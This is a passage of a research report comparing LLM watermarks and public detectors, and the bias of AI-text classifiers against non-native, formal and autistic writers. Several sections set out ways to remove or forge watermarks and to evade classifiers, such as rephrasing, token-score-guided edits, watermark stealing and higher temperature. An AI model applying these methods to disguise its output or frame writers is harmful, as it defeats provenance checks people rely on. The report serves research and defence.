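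With equally varied output, TextSeal2 detected 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than TextSeal on three models. Compared with textGrain, TextSeal2 detected 11 points more on Llama-3.1-8B, about the same share on Qwen3.5-9B and 5 points fewer on Qwen3.5-27B.

A larger difference appeared with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to some point, discards the rest and writes the next token itself. In these tests, the large model wrote 37% of the text this way. Most watermarking schemes use a second key for these tokens or leave them unmarked, which weakens the signal.

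TextSeal2 keeps them under the same keys by treating Gumbel-max as a race. Each candidate token runs a track whose length depends on the key, at a speed equal to the token's probability. The first to finish is chosen. When the draft token finishes, the distances the other candidates still have to run are as random as the lengths of new tracks. The software can therefore use these distances for a second race that decides which drafts to keep and which token comes next, without changing the large model's word probabilities.

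The table gives detection rates for unedited 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B at equal variety and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Watermark | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain with a second key | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain with OpenAI's own method | – | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI's method for speculative decoding nearly closes the gap, but the large model then accepts fewer drafts and produces 5% fewer tokens per round. Under ordinary decoding, textGrain and SynthID-Text tie, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches the company tested.

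The choice of model and settings can affect detection more than the choice of watermark. At the settings used in most tests, TextSeal2 was detectable in 91% of 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B but only 71% of those from Qwen3.5-27B. Lowering the smaller model's temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduced detection to 56%. textGrain's rates were almost the same as TextSeal2's in each case.

TextSeal2's advantages over textGrain hardly help once someone edits the text. In the same editing tests, TextSeal2 was detectable in 64% of answers after 10% of the words were replaced, 27% after 20% were replaced, and 6% after paraphrasing. Each figure is within three percentage points of textGrain's. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.95, which leaves less variety, increased detection after paraphrasing by only one point.

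### Estimating how much someone has edited

The merged keys also make it possible to estimate, without the original, how much of a text someone has changed. Each key can use a different context width. Since edits disrupt wide contexts more than narrow ones, the gap between the keys' scores shows how heavy the editing was.

In one test, Sander and colleagues merged six keys with widths from 2 to 10 and replaced 12% of the tokens at random. Their estimate of the replaced share was 11.7% when pooled over 1,000 answers, but only 5.9% for a typical single answer of 200 tokens. The method is therefore much better suited to large collections than to one person's essay.

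It also makes the watermark more fragile. After the same 12% replacement, the detector found the watermark in 33% of answers, compared with 58% for the standard version, in which both keys have a width of three. A provider would have to choose between knowing how much a text has changed and detecting more of the changed texts.

### Mistral's Keyrings and TextOrca

The French company Mistral announced Keyrings, another Gumbel-max watermark, on 2 December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes the watermark and its detector, TextOrca. Keyrings holds several sets of keys and secretly picks one for each request, so the same question can get a different answer each time. More sets make the answers more varied, but they also give the detector more possibilities to account for, because it has no record of which set a request used. Mistral can also mix in fresh noise, as TextSeal2 does.

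TextOrca gives more weight to some tokens than to others and produces a conservative p-value. Mistral reports that TextOrca finds more watermarked answers than TextSeal's own detector does in the same TextSeal output. Some of the recent progress therefore comes from better detectors, which a provider can apply to text it has already marked. Sander and colleagues also raised detection of TextSeal2 from 63% to 78% at 100 tokens by using a second language model to estimate each token's entropy and giving less weight to predictable tokens.

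Keyrings was detectable in 91% to 95% of 256-token outputs from a model that Mistral calls ML4, at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. When Mistral compared watermarks that reduced variety by the same amount, Keyrings did better than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. It also did better than them on two Qwen models. Mistral also used a computer to check the proofs of the method's guarantees.

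These figures can't be compared directly with Meta's 91% for TextSeal2, because Mistral used longer texts, other models and a different level of variety. OpenAI's 80% and 95% were measured at a false positive rate ten times as high. In each company's tests, its own watermark also performed as well as its rivals' or better, and nobody outside OpenAI could test the original textGrain code.

Mistral's summary of its results gives detection rates only for unedited text. OpenAI and Meta both report editing tests, but their headline comparisons with other watermarks also use unedited text. The companies have mostly competed on detecting shorter passages, keeping answers varied and generating text quickly. OpenAI's figure of 17% after synonym replacement and Meta's 5% after paraphrasing are more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a revised essay came from ChatGPT.

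## Meta's test of a public watermark detector

A watermark is only useful to people who can check for it. Someone who receives a suspicious email can't run Anthropic's or OpenAI's detector, because both companies limit access to selected organisations. The usual argument for restricting access is that anyone trying to remove or forge a watermark could use a public detector to check their progress. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a public detector would help such attackers.

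Secrecy also creates problems for honest users. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical record but doesn't want to show the summary to the AI provider. They also point out that a court could hardly rely on a provider's own detector in a case against that provider.

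### What an attacker gains from a detector

Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had the open model Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 questions from Reddit, in about 360 tokens on average. They used software to try to remove the watermark from these answers, and to forge it in human-written answers that averaged 220 tokens. They tested the green list and Gumbel-max watermarks, each with one key and with two, and set the false positive rate at 1 in 1,000. Gumbel-max with two keys is Meta's TextSeal.

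The table gives the range of success rates across the four watermarks. The attacker had either no detector, a detector that answered only yes or no, or a detector that showed a score for every token.

| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by changing up to 10% of words | 2–34% | 2–40% | 16–99% |
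| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by changing up to 10% of words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1–56% |

Keeping the detector secret did little to prevent watermark removal. Rephrasing without a detector removed the watermark in 70% to 95% of cases, and access to a yes-or-no verdict raised that rate by 4 to 11 percentage points. The verdict helped mainly by showing the attacker when to stop, which also kept the rephrased texts slightly closer to the originals. The researchers did most of the rephrasing with a small model related to the one that wrote the answers. An unrelated model of similar size, Gemma 3 4B, removed TextSeal's watermark from 99% of texts without a detector.

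This result depends on how easily rephrasing removes today's watermarks. If a future watermark survived most rephrasing, access to a detector might help an attacker much more.

Forgery depended far more on what the detector showed. When it gave only a verdict, the forgery rate was about 1% or lower, hardly better than chance. When it showed a score for every token, rephrasing forged the one-key green-list watermark in 79% of texts, and changing a tenth of the words forged the one-key Gumbel-max watermark in 56%. The researchers conclude that a provider shouldn't release a detector that shows token scores. They argue that showing the p-value of the whole text is almost as risky, because someone who sends enough queries can estimate the token scores from it.

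*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers also add random noise to the scores, so that the effect of a single word is hard to see. In an article with the same title, Pang (2024) reports that the noise reduced forgery to 0% in a test on the green list, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise was less effective against removal, where an attacker can succeed with nearly random changes. Pang therefore also recommends limiting queries and verifying users' identities.

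### One public key and one private key

Milis and colleagues propose that the provider release a detector for one of TextSeal's two keys and keep the other key secret. Anyone could then run the public test, while the provider and its trusted partners could also run a combined test with both keys.

Someone who uses the public detector to guide their edits can see and change only the public score. This creates an imbalance that the provider can measure as

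T = S(public) − S(private),

where S is the total score of the text under each key. Each token had the same chance of coming from either key, so in an untouched text the two scores should be similar. If T is far above zero, someone has probably forged the watermark. If it is far below zero, someone has probably tried to remove it.

To decide how large a gap between the public-key and private-key scores is suspicious, the software takes the difference between the two scores at each token and randomly reverses the sign of some of these differences. It repeats this 50,000 times to see how large the gap, T, becomes by chance. In untouched watermarked answers, the typical p-value was about 1 in 6 million with the public key and 1 in 10 million with the private key. In one set of forgeries, the typical p-value was 1 in 100 million with the public key but 1 in 2 with the private key.

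The provider runs the combined test first. If that test detects a watermark, the provider uses the imbalance test to check for forgery. Otherwise, the provider uses it to check for removal. The next table shows how often various attacks on TextSeal succeeded. The last column counts only texts that also went undetected by the imbalance test.

| Attack | Fools the public test | Fools the combined test | Escapes both private tests |
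|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing, no detector | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Removal by rephrasing, token scores | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Removal, 10% of words, no detector | 32% | 7% | 7% |
| Removal, 10% of words, token scores | 99.8% | 79% | 32% |
| Removal, 20% of words, token scores | 99.9% | 99% | 3% |
| Forgery, 20% of words, token scores | 99% | 85% | 19% |

An attacker who used the token scores for rephrasing therefore did worse against the provider than one who rephrased without a detector. But the scores helped with small edits. When the attacker changed a tenth of the words, 32% of the texts escaped both private tests, compared with 7% without a detector. When the attacker changed a fifth of the words, the imbalance became so obvious that only 3% escaped. The researchers found a similar pattern when they split the keys of a green-list watermark and a version of SynthID-Text.

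An attacker who knows about the imbalance test can try to change the public score enough to fool the combined test while keeping the gap small. The best such attack using token scores forged the watermark in 45% of texts. Removal by rephrasing reached 99% with the detector, compared with a little over 80% at the same setting without it. Heavier rephrasing without the detector reached 98%. Milis and colleagues describe the added risk as real but bounded. That seems fair for removal, but a check that misses 45% of careful forgeries is weak protection for anyone who relies on it.

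Attackers who had only the yes-or-no verdict did much worse. In one experiment, they replaced up to 40% of the text, word by word, until the public verdict changed. They fooled the public detector 99% of the time but fooled the combined test only 10% of the time. The imbalance test caught none of these texts, because edits made without scores weaken both halves of the watermark equally. The combined test did better simply because it had twice as much evidence.

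That extra evidence also means the public gets a weaker detector. The public test missed 9% of the unedited answers, while the combined test missed 1.7%. On the first 100 tokens of each answer, the public test found the watermark in 25% of texts and the combined test found it in 58%.

The public can't run the private tests either, so if the public detector showed token scores, a forged text could fool its users almost every time, even if the provider could later prove the forgery. Splitting the key therefore mainly helps a provider defend itself against a false accusation. Readers who rely on the public result are better protected if the detector answers only yes or no.

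The case for a public detector is strongest for text that nobody has tried to disguise. Milis and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know whether a personal AI agent wrote an email they received. Other platforms could build the detector into their own checks, which would help with the EU's requirement that marking systems work together where feasible. The evidence for releasing a detector is still limited, because the researchers tested their own versions of the watermarks on small open models, and several of the researchers helped design TextSeal.

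### Forgery without a detector

Keeping the detector private doesn't prevent forgery, because an attacker may be able to learn the watermark from the model's output. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) did this for less than $50 in queries. They could then produce new text on a topic of their choice that passed as watermarked more than 80% of the time. Their main target was a green-list variant that earlier researchers had considered safe.

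Their estimate of the green lists also made the watermark easier to remove. On long texts, an ordinary paraphraser almost never removed it, and no other method they tried without the estimate succeeded more than 25% of the time. With the estimate, the success rate rose above 80%. This contradicts the common belief that a watermark that is easier to forge is at least harder to remove.

More recent work suggests that forgery may need even less material. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100 pairs of human texts and watermarked paraphrases to forge watermarks, with no access to a detector. They report strong results across six watermarking schemes.

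How easily someone can learn a watermark depends on its design. When Milis and colleagues tried to learn TextSeal's watermark from its output, they could forge it in most texts with a context width of two, but in at most 3% with a width of three. However, Jovanović and colleagues learned a scheme that also used three preceding tokens. Usually only one of those tokens affected the green list at each step, which probably made the lists easier to learn.

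Using several keys has a similar trade-off. Pang reports that attackers who tried to learn a green-list watermark succeeded in forging it 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three and almost never with more than seven. But with more than seven keys, an attacker could remove the watermark more than 97% of the time by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging out the keys' effects.

The simplest forgery requires no knowledge of the watermark. Pang and colleagues took watermarked text and asked GPT-4 to make it false or reverse its meaning by changing fewer than three words in a sentence. In one example, GPT-4 changed a description of an early computer from 1,000 times faster than its rivals to 1,000 times slower. The detector still found the watermark in 94% of the altered texts. The researchers read 100 of them and judged that 92 were fluent and either contradicted the original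 or contained errors.

Meta's researchers also inserted offensive words at random. In a typical 200-token text, they could add 40 before the detector stopped finding the watermark. They could add more when the watermark was better able to survive editing.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to expose such changes by putting two watermarks in the same text. One survives edits and the other breaks easily, so the detector can report whether a text is intact, altered or unmarked. Milis and colleagues tried a related idea by giving TextSeal's public key a wider context than its private key. This made ordinary rephrasing more noticeable, but it also made the watermark so much easier to remove that the provider was worse off overall.

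A watermark isn't proof of who wrote something, because it can be forged. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't account for forgery, though it may sound convincing in a disciplinary hearing. Someone could reword a student's own essay so that it carries a provider's watermark. If a watermark also contained a user's identity, a forger could frame that person. If there were enough forgeries, people would have reason to doubt genuine results too.

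Pang and colleagues conclude that robust watermarks are "not suitable as proof of content authenticity alone". If a case depends on one sentence, an investigator needs an exact match with text the model produced.

### Watermarks that anyone can verify

Cryptographers have tried to make watermarks that anyone can check but only the provider can create. Fairoze and colleagues do this with a digital signature. The software signs the opening stretch of a text with a private key, then hides the signature in the text that follows. It regenerates each short stretch until a public formula converts it into the right bits of the signature. A reader can recover the signature and verify it with a public key.

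To forge this watermark, someone would have to break the signature or copy a long enough stretch of genuine output. Changing the meaning of the signed stretch invalidates the signature, but so does ordinary editing. In tests by Fairoze and colleagues, one signature took up about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and the detector needs a complete one. If an editor changes 1% of the tokens at random, a given stretch of 1,000 tokens has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of remaining intact.

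The watermark's effect on quality is disputed. Fairoze and colleagues prove that readers without the public key can't tell marked text from ordinary output, provided that the model has enough freedom to choose words in each stretch of text. GPT-4 Turbo gave their marked and unmarked texts similar scores. But when Luan and colleagues tested the scheme on a different model, the watermarked model solved none of the programming problems, compared with 55% without a watermark, and wrote far less fluent prose. This is probably because their model often had too few plausible words to choose from. In their robustness tests, the watermark also failed after words were replaced with synonyms.

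*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposes using one neural network to add the watermark and another to detect it. This is meant to prevent people who have the detector from working out how to add the watermark. In tests by Luan and colleagues, the watermark survived synonym replacement but not paraphrasing. The detector also wrongly flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts, and the provider can't set the detector's threshold to achieve a chosen false positive rate.

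A robust signature would have to cover a text's meaning instead of its exact words. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) examines this problem for images. The provider would sign a numerical summary of the image that stays nearly the same after harmless edits. Finding a different image with a matching summary would have to be practically impossible. The paper shows that such a watermark is possible in principle if this kind of summary exists, but according to Milis and colleagues, today's summaries aren't robust enough to make it practical.

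In *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the provider signs a short code and publishes it in a registry instead of hiding a whole signature in the text. Each token gives a little evidence for the code, as in an ordinary statistical watermark, so some tokens can change without ruining the result. In a test on 30 texts of 2,000 tokens, the detector accepted between 96.7% and 100% of them after edits such as deleting or replacing a tenth of the tokens. At 500 tokens, random deletion reduced the acceptance rate to 80%.

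Fu and colleagues haven't shown that the public check can work securely, because their prototype uses a placeholder for it. They also didn't test paraphrasing, and they don't rule out forgery by someone who uses the detector. The detector wrongly accepted none of the 90 control texts, but a sample that small can't rule out a false positive rate of 3%. The result is also hard to explain, because unmarked text should agree with a registered code about half the time. The detector's threshold was one half, so it should have accepted many of the control texts.

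In the VOW system, designed by Luan and colleagues, the provider keeps the key, but others can check its answer. The provider first publishes a signed record that commits it to a key and a detection method. To check a text, an organisation's software disguises each combination of tokens before sending it. The provider applies its key and returns the results with a proof that it used the key it committed to. The organisation then removes the disguise and calculates the verdict itself.

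The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a false result, and a court could recheck the verdict later without the provider's help. This addresses both problems that Fairoze and colleagues raised, but it requires sending about 13.5 times as much data as the text contains. The watermark is still a green list, so it has the same weakness to paraphrasing.

VOW also doesn't prevent forgery, because the organisation learns whether each combination of tokens is on the green list. Luan and colleagues used this feedback to produce 1,000 texts without the provider's model or key, all of which passed the check. The texts were only slightly less fluent than genuine watermarked ones. A provider might normally notice a forger's unusual queries, but VOW disguises queries to protect organisations' documents, which also hides what a forger is testing.

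## The TOEFL essay study and false accusations by AI-text classifiers

Someone without access to a provider's watermark detector can still use an AI-text classifier, and many schools do. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used such tools regularly. They also point out that a plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied, while a classifier gives only a verdict and a score. A student who gets a wrong verdict therefore has little evidence to dispute.

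The best-known study of whose writing AI-text classifiers wrongly flag as AI-written dates from early 2023. Several groups have since repeated, criticised or extended it, with mixed results.

### Seven classifiers and 91 exam essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular classifiers, including GPTZero and Originality.AI, on two sets of essays. (A different Liang led the WaterPark tests.) The first set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. These essays dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT couldn't have written them. The second set, used for comparison, was 88 essays by US eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old.

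On average, the classifiers wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one, so a teacher who tried every tool would have found a false positive for almost every TOEFL essay.

### Perplexity

The researchers' explanation is that many classifiers treat predictable writing as a sign of AI. The usual measure is perplexity. A reference language model reads the text and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

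perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*),

where *p* is the probability of each token and the sum covers the whole text. If every token had a probability of 1 in 12, the perplexity would be 12. The model would be as uncertain as if it were guessing between 12 equally likely tokens each time.

Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. So does the writing of someone with a small vocabulary who relies on common words and simple sentences. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured the same two sets of essays with a newer reference model. The average scores correspond to a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. But the groups overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in eight of the American essays was more predictable than the average TOEFL essay.

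The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that a watermark detector's statistical test doesn't depend on how someone writes. The detector's errors therefore differ from those of a classifier.

To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays so that they sounded more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of flagged essays fell from 61% to 12%. The researchers then had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the flagged share rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT's own style could explain part of that increase, but not the decrease in the first test, where ChatGPT also edited the essays.

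This leaves non-native writers with an odd incentive. As Liang and colleagues note, they may need AI to make their own work look human.

### What the comparison can't settle

The gap between 61% and 5% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 179 essays. But 91 essays from one forum can't represent everyone who writes English as a second language, and the researchers called their work a pilot study. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) criticise the small sample in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They also mistakenly object that the study doesn't identify the classifiers; its methods section lists all seven.

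The comparison group is a bigger problem because the two sets of writers differed in age, country, assignment and reason for writing, as well as in first language. Exam candidates often learn a fixed essay structure, which could make their writing predictable in any language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of classifiers for Russian, suggests that some apparent differences between groups may come from the conditions in which those groups usually write.

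Text length may also matter. Chambers and Kelley report a response from Turnitin, which sells a widely used classifier. The company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Turnitin was assessing its own product, but other researchers agree that short texts are harder to classify.

### Later tests on non-native writing

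Al Ali and colleagues ran the original essays through Plagramme, a current commercial classifier. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. That is still a high error rate, though much lower than in 2023, when the classifiers averaged 61% on the TOEFL essays and the best one scored 48%. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with perplexity, so some other feature of the essays must have caused the errors.

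The researchers found no such gap in Czech, where essays by non-native writers were on average less predictable than those by native pupils. A small vocabulary lowers perplexity, but grammar and spelling mistakes raise it, and Czech has many word endings that learners can get wrong. Essays by more advanced learners were more predictable than those by less advanced ones, so bias against non-native writers may depend on the learner's proficiency as well as the language.

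The table compares tests that give a false positive rate for non-native writers or English learners. A dash means the study had no native comparison group.

| Study | Human texts | Classifier | Non-native writers or learners | Native writers or other pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL and 88 US essays | Average of seven | 61% | 5% |
| Al Ali and colleagues | The same essays | Plagramme | 23% | 0% |
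| Al Ali and colleagues | 100 Czech essays per group | Plagramme | 2% | 1% |
| Basu and colleagues | About 4,000 US school essays per group | Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| Park and colleagues | 104,752 manuscripts from before ChatGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | 25% | – |
| Park and colleagues | The same manuscripts | Binoculars | 0.0% | – |

The school essays come from *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), a benchmark from Superhuman, which owns Grammarly. *BAID* tested Desklib, an open classifier, at its default threshold. Stowe and colleagues also tested Desklib on US school essays, from an overlapping collection, but first adjusted the threshold for this kind of writing. The gap between English learners and other pupils then almost disappeared, at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A school that uses a classifier without checking its threshold on its own students' work could get the worse result.

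Stowe and colleagues have the largest sample with detailed information about the writers. They tested 16 classifiers on 41,743 essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Their analysis accounted for gender, ethnicity, family income, text length and perplexity. Most classifiers were more likely to flag essays by English learners, but the effect was usually small. It was large in a few, with a gap of 0.18 for one version of the DeTeCtive classifier. The more accurate classifiers generally showed less bias.

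Seven classifiers flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other pupils, but only one did so for White English learners. The sample had nearly eight times as many non-White learners as White ones, which makes a small difference easier to detect among them and could explain part of the contrast.

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, avoided differences in topic by using 5,138 essays on two questions, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Language proficiency, and whether a writer used English as a foreign, second or first language, affected the accuracy of almost every classifier they tested. But their accuracy measure combines human essays with AI essays written to imitate each group, so it doesn't show how often each group would be falsely accused.

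### Professional editing and formal prose

If poor English were the main cause of false flags, professional editing should reduce them. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested this on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version corrected by a human editor. The author and content stayed the same, so only the language differed. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

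The same edits had opposite effects on different classifiers. On texts written before ChatGPT, editing reduced the false positive rate of the classifier MAGE from 17% to 8% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%. The effects were generally larger when the editor had changed more of the text. A researcher who pays for editing can therefore be more or less likely to have their text flagged as AI-written, depending on which classifier the journal uses.

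Before editing, the 13 classifiers' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The highest rates reflect the threshold more than non-native writing. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. Li and Wan reproduce results at the same threshold from RAID, a large general benchmark. GLTR, an early tool based on word predictability, flagged 99.3% of the human texts in RAID and 99.9% of the non-native manuscripts. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut its rate on RAID to 0.05%. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also had similar rates on both collections, so there is little sign that these three tools falsely flagged non-native academics unusually often.

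Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that writers of fluent, formal prose, including native speakers, are most at risk of false accusation. One popular classifier, with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, flagged 56% of formal essays by native speakers. Smirnov also found that small grammar corrections raised the AI scores of essays by non-native writers by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for writing that was already fluent.

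Ideally, a classifier would compare how likely an AI is to write a text with how likely a person is to write it. A formal opening such as "There are several reasons for this" is likely from both, so it should count for very little. A simple perplexity test measures only how predictable the text is to a model, so it treats the phrase as suspicious. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly correct for this by comparing a text's predictability with the level a model predicts for that kind of passage, and in Smirnov's tests they didn't single out formal writers.

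These results and those of the TOEFL study could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a learner's limited vocabulary and an academic's polished phrasing can each make a text predictable. Which group is falsely flagged more often depends on the classifier, its threshold and the writers each group is compared with.

Some non-native English writers also use AI. Kapadia, writing for the publishing-services company Enago, describes a study of letters in a dermatology journal. A classifier flagged letters by non-native authors more often than letters by US authors in 2024, but found no major gap in 2020, before ChatGPT. If the classifier were simply biased against non-native English, the gap should have appeared in both years. AI use, perhaps just to correct the language, could plausibly explain at least part of the 2024 gap.

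### Dialects

Researchers have studied dialects much less. Basu and colleagues tested AI-text detection on social media posts and text messages in African American English, Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore) and Standard American English. The classifier Desklib wrongly flagged 80% of the 19,180 human texts in African American English, 74% of the 10,000 in Singlish and 65% of the 8,070 in Standard American English.

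The tool's results differed between dialects, but it was useless on all three. In African American English and Singlish, it flagged about two thirds of the AI-written versions, a lower rate than for the human originals. The texts were very short, and they came from separate collections that could differ in more than dialect. Another classifier, E5-small, flagged 65% of the Singlish texts but only 3% of those in Standard American English. Its published figures for African American English are inconsistent with each other, as are the dialect figures for a third classifier, RADAR.

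Smirnov concludes, by contrast, that classifiers penalise formal prose rather than non-standard English. The study used language from CORAAL, a collection of African American speech, and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. At a threshold that caught 90% of AI text from familiar sources, false positives were near zero for both. The two studies used different classifiers, thresholds and kinds of text, so neither refutes the other.

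The school essays don't resolve the question. Most of the classifiers that Stowe and colleagues tested were less likely to flag essays by Black pupils and more likely to flag those by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. But ethnicity doesn't determine dialect, and many Black pupils write their school essays in standard English.

No published study appears to have measured how often classifiers wrongly flag Nigerian English or Indian English. Hinglish is the closest case, but it mixes Hindi and English, whereas Indian English is a variety of English. A vendor that claims its tool is fair to writers in Lagos or Delhi would have to produce its own evidence.

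### How an average hides a group

A classifier with a low overall false positive rate can still be dangerous for a minority of writers. Suppose 10,000 students submit essays they wrote themselves, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, but the rate is 8% for a group that makes up one tenth of the students.

| Writers | Essays | False flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
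| Everyone else | 9,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| All students | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1%. But students in the group are 36 times as likely as other students to be wrongly flagged, and they make up four out of five wrongly flagged students despite being only a tenth of the class.

The risk also grows over a course. If each essay were an independent test, a student in the group who submitted ten would have a 57% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 2% for other students. But a person's style stays much the same from one essay to the next, so a classifier would probably flag the same few people repeatedly, and a teacher might mistake the repetition for stronger evidence.

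Small tests can miss a problem of this kind. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British education think tank HEPI, mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments that found no false positives. If a tenth of those assignments had come from the group in the example, there would still be about a one in five chance of no false positives. A test has to include enough writers from each group and report each group's results separately.

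Chambers and Kelley tested whether a classifier flags autistic people's writing as AI-generated more often than other people's. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and similar general forums through a 2019 OpenAI classifier, which flagged 1.7% of all posts. When they cut the posts to 300 words each to remove differences in length, the rates were 1.7% for the autism forums and 1.2% for the others. The difference is only 0.5 percentage points, but if people wrote all the posts, the false-flag rate was about 40% higher for the autism forums. The researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-generated.

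### Rewritten AI text and the cost of fewer false flags

Dishonest students may be able to evade the classifiers that frighten honest ones. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, then asked it to make them more literary. The highest detection rate among the seven classifiers fell from 100% to 13%. A similar request for more technical language cut the highest rate on fake scientific abstracts from 68% to 28%.

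Just making a model's word choices more random can have the same effect. When Smirnov raised the temperature, a classifier labeled 86 of 100 texts as human, although it had previously caught all of them.

Some newer classifiers are harder to evade. Basu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrite school essays in a natural tone, without stock AI phrases such as "delve into". Desklib still detected about 99% of them, while RADAR detected about 60%. But at its default threshold, Desklib also flagged 15% to 23% of the human essays, depending on whether the writer was an English learner.

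A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also catches less AI text, and the size of that loss varies widely. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites an audit of four classifiers on 1,992 passages from six everyday genres. The open classifiers misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI text. With the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, only one commercial system could still detect AI text.

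A stricter threshold can reduce false positives and still catch most AI text if that text comes from a familiar model. In one of Smirnov's tests, the classifier flagged 40% of formal essays by native speakers at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. A stricter threshold reduced this to 5.5% and still caught 90% of the AI text from familiar sources. But to catch 90% of the text from models that weren't in its training data, the classifier had to flag 69% of formal human writing from a new source.

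Smirnov compared 56 classifiers and found that those best at detecting text from unfamiliar models generally flagged formal human writing more often, and none did well on both counts. Stowe and colleagues found instead that more accurate classifiers were less biased, but they measured accuracy on AI essays that closely matched their human ones. A school can't count on such a close match, because students can switch to a new model as soon as it comes out.

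Retraining isn't an easy fix either. Smirnov tried several methods for making classifiers ignore predictability, and none reduced false flags without weakening detection of text from new models or shifting the errors to other writers. Adjusting a classifier to one group's writing reduced its false positive rate on formal essays from 68% to 42%, but similar adjustments could raise another group's rate to as high as 80%. Adding formal human writing to the training data did help, but developers would need to collect examples for every kind of writer.

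Binoculars has the same trade-off. It had almost no false positives on the non-native manuscripts and didn't flag formal writers more often than others. But Smirnov found that it detected 16% of text from unfamiliar models, compared with 97% for a trained classifier with the same false positive rate.

### From a flag to an accusation

A classifier's false positive harms a student only if someone acts on it, and teachers can accuse students without any software. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of US teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White and Latino teenagers. Yet most of the classifiers that Stowe and colleagues tested flagged Black pupils' essays less often than other pupils' essays. The survey relies on teenagers' own accounts, and their schools didn't necessarily use the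 same classifiers, but the contrast suggests that biased software doesn't fully explain why Black teenagers reported more false accusations.

Chambers and Kelley also mention an autistic student whose professor falsely accused her of using AI. She thought her "formulaic" writing might have resembled a chatbot's. In another case, a professor faced the same accusation over emails and attributed the accusation to being autistic.

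Having a person check the classifier's verdict may help, depending on the person. Stowe and colleagues had three experts judge a mix of human and AI-written essays. The experts were right between 45% and 53% of the time, no better than chance, although they showed no significant bias against any group. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a test in which five people who used language models every day made only one mistake on 300 articles. A check by a teacher without that experience may add little except confidence in the software's verdict.

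## Watermark errors across languages, dialects and proofread writing

AI-text classifiers rely on style, and in the 2023 study they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays. A watermark detector instead tests for a match with a secret key, so in principle it should treat all writers alike. In practice, this depends on how the detector counts evidence. Even an accurate detector can lead to unfair accusations, because people who write in a second language have more reason to ask a model to correct their work.

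### Why style should not matter

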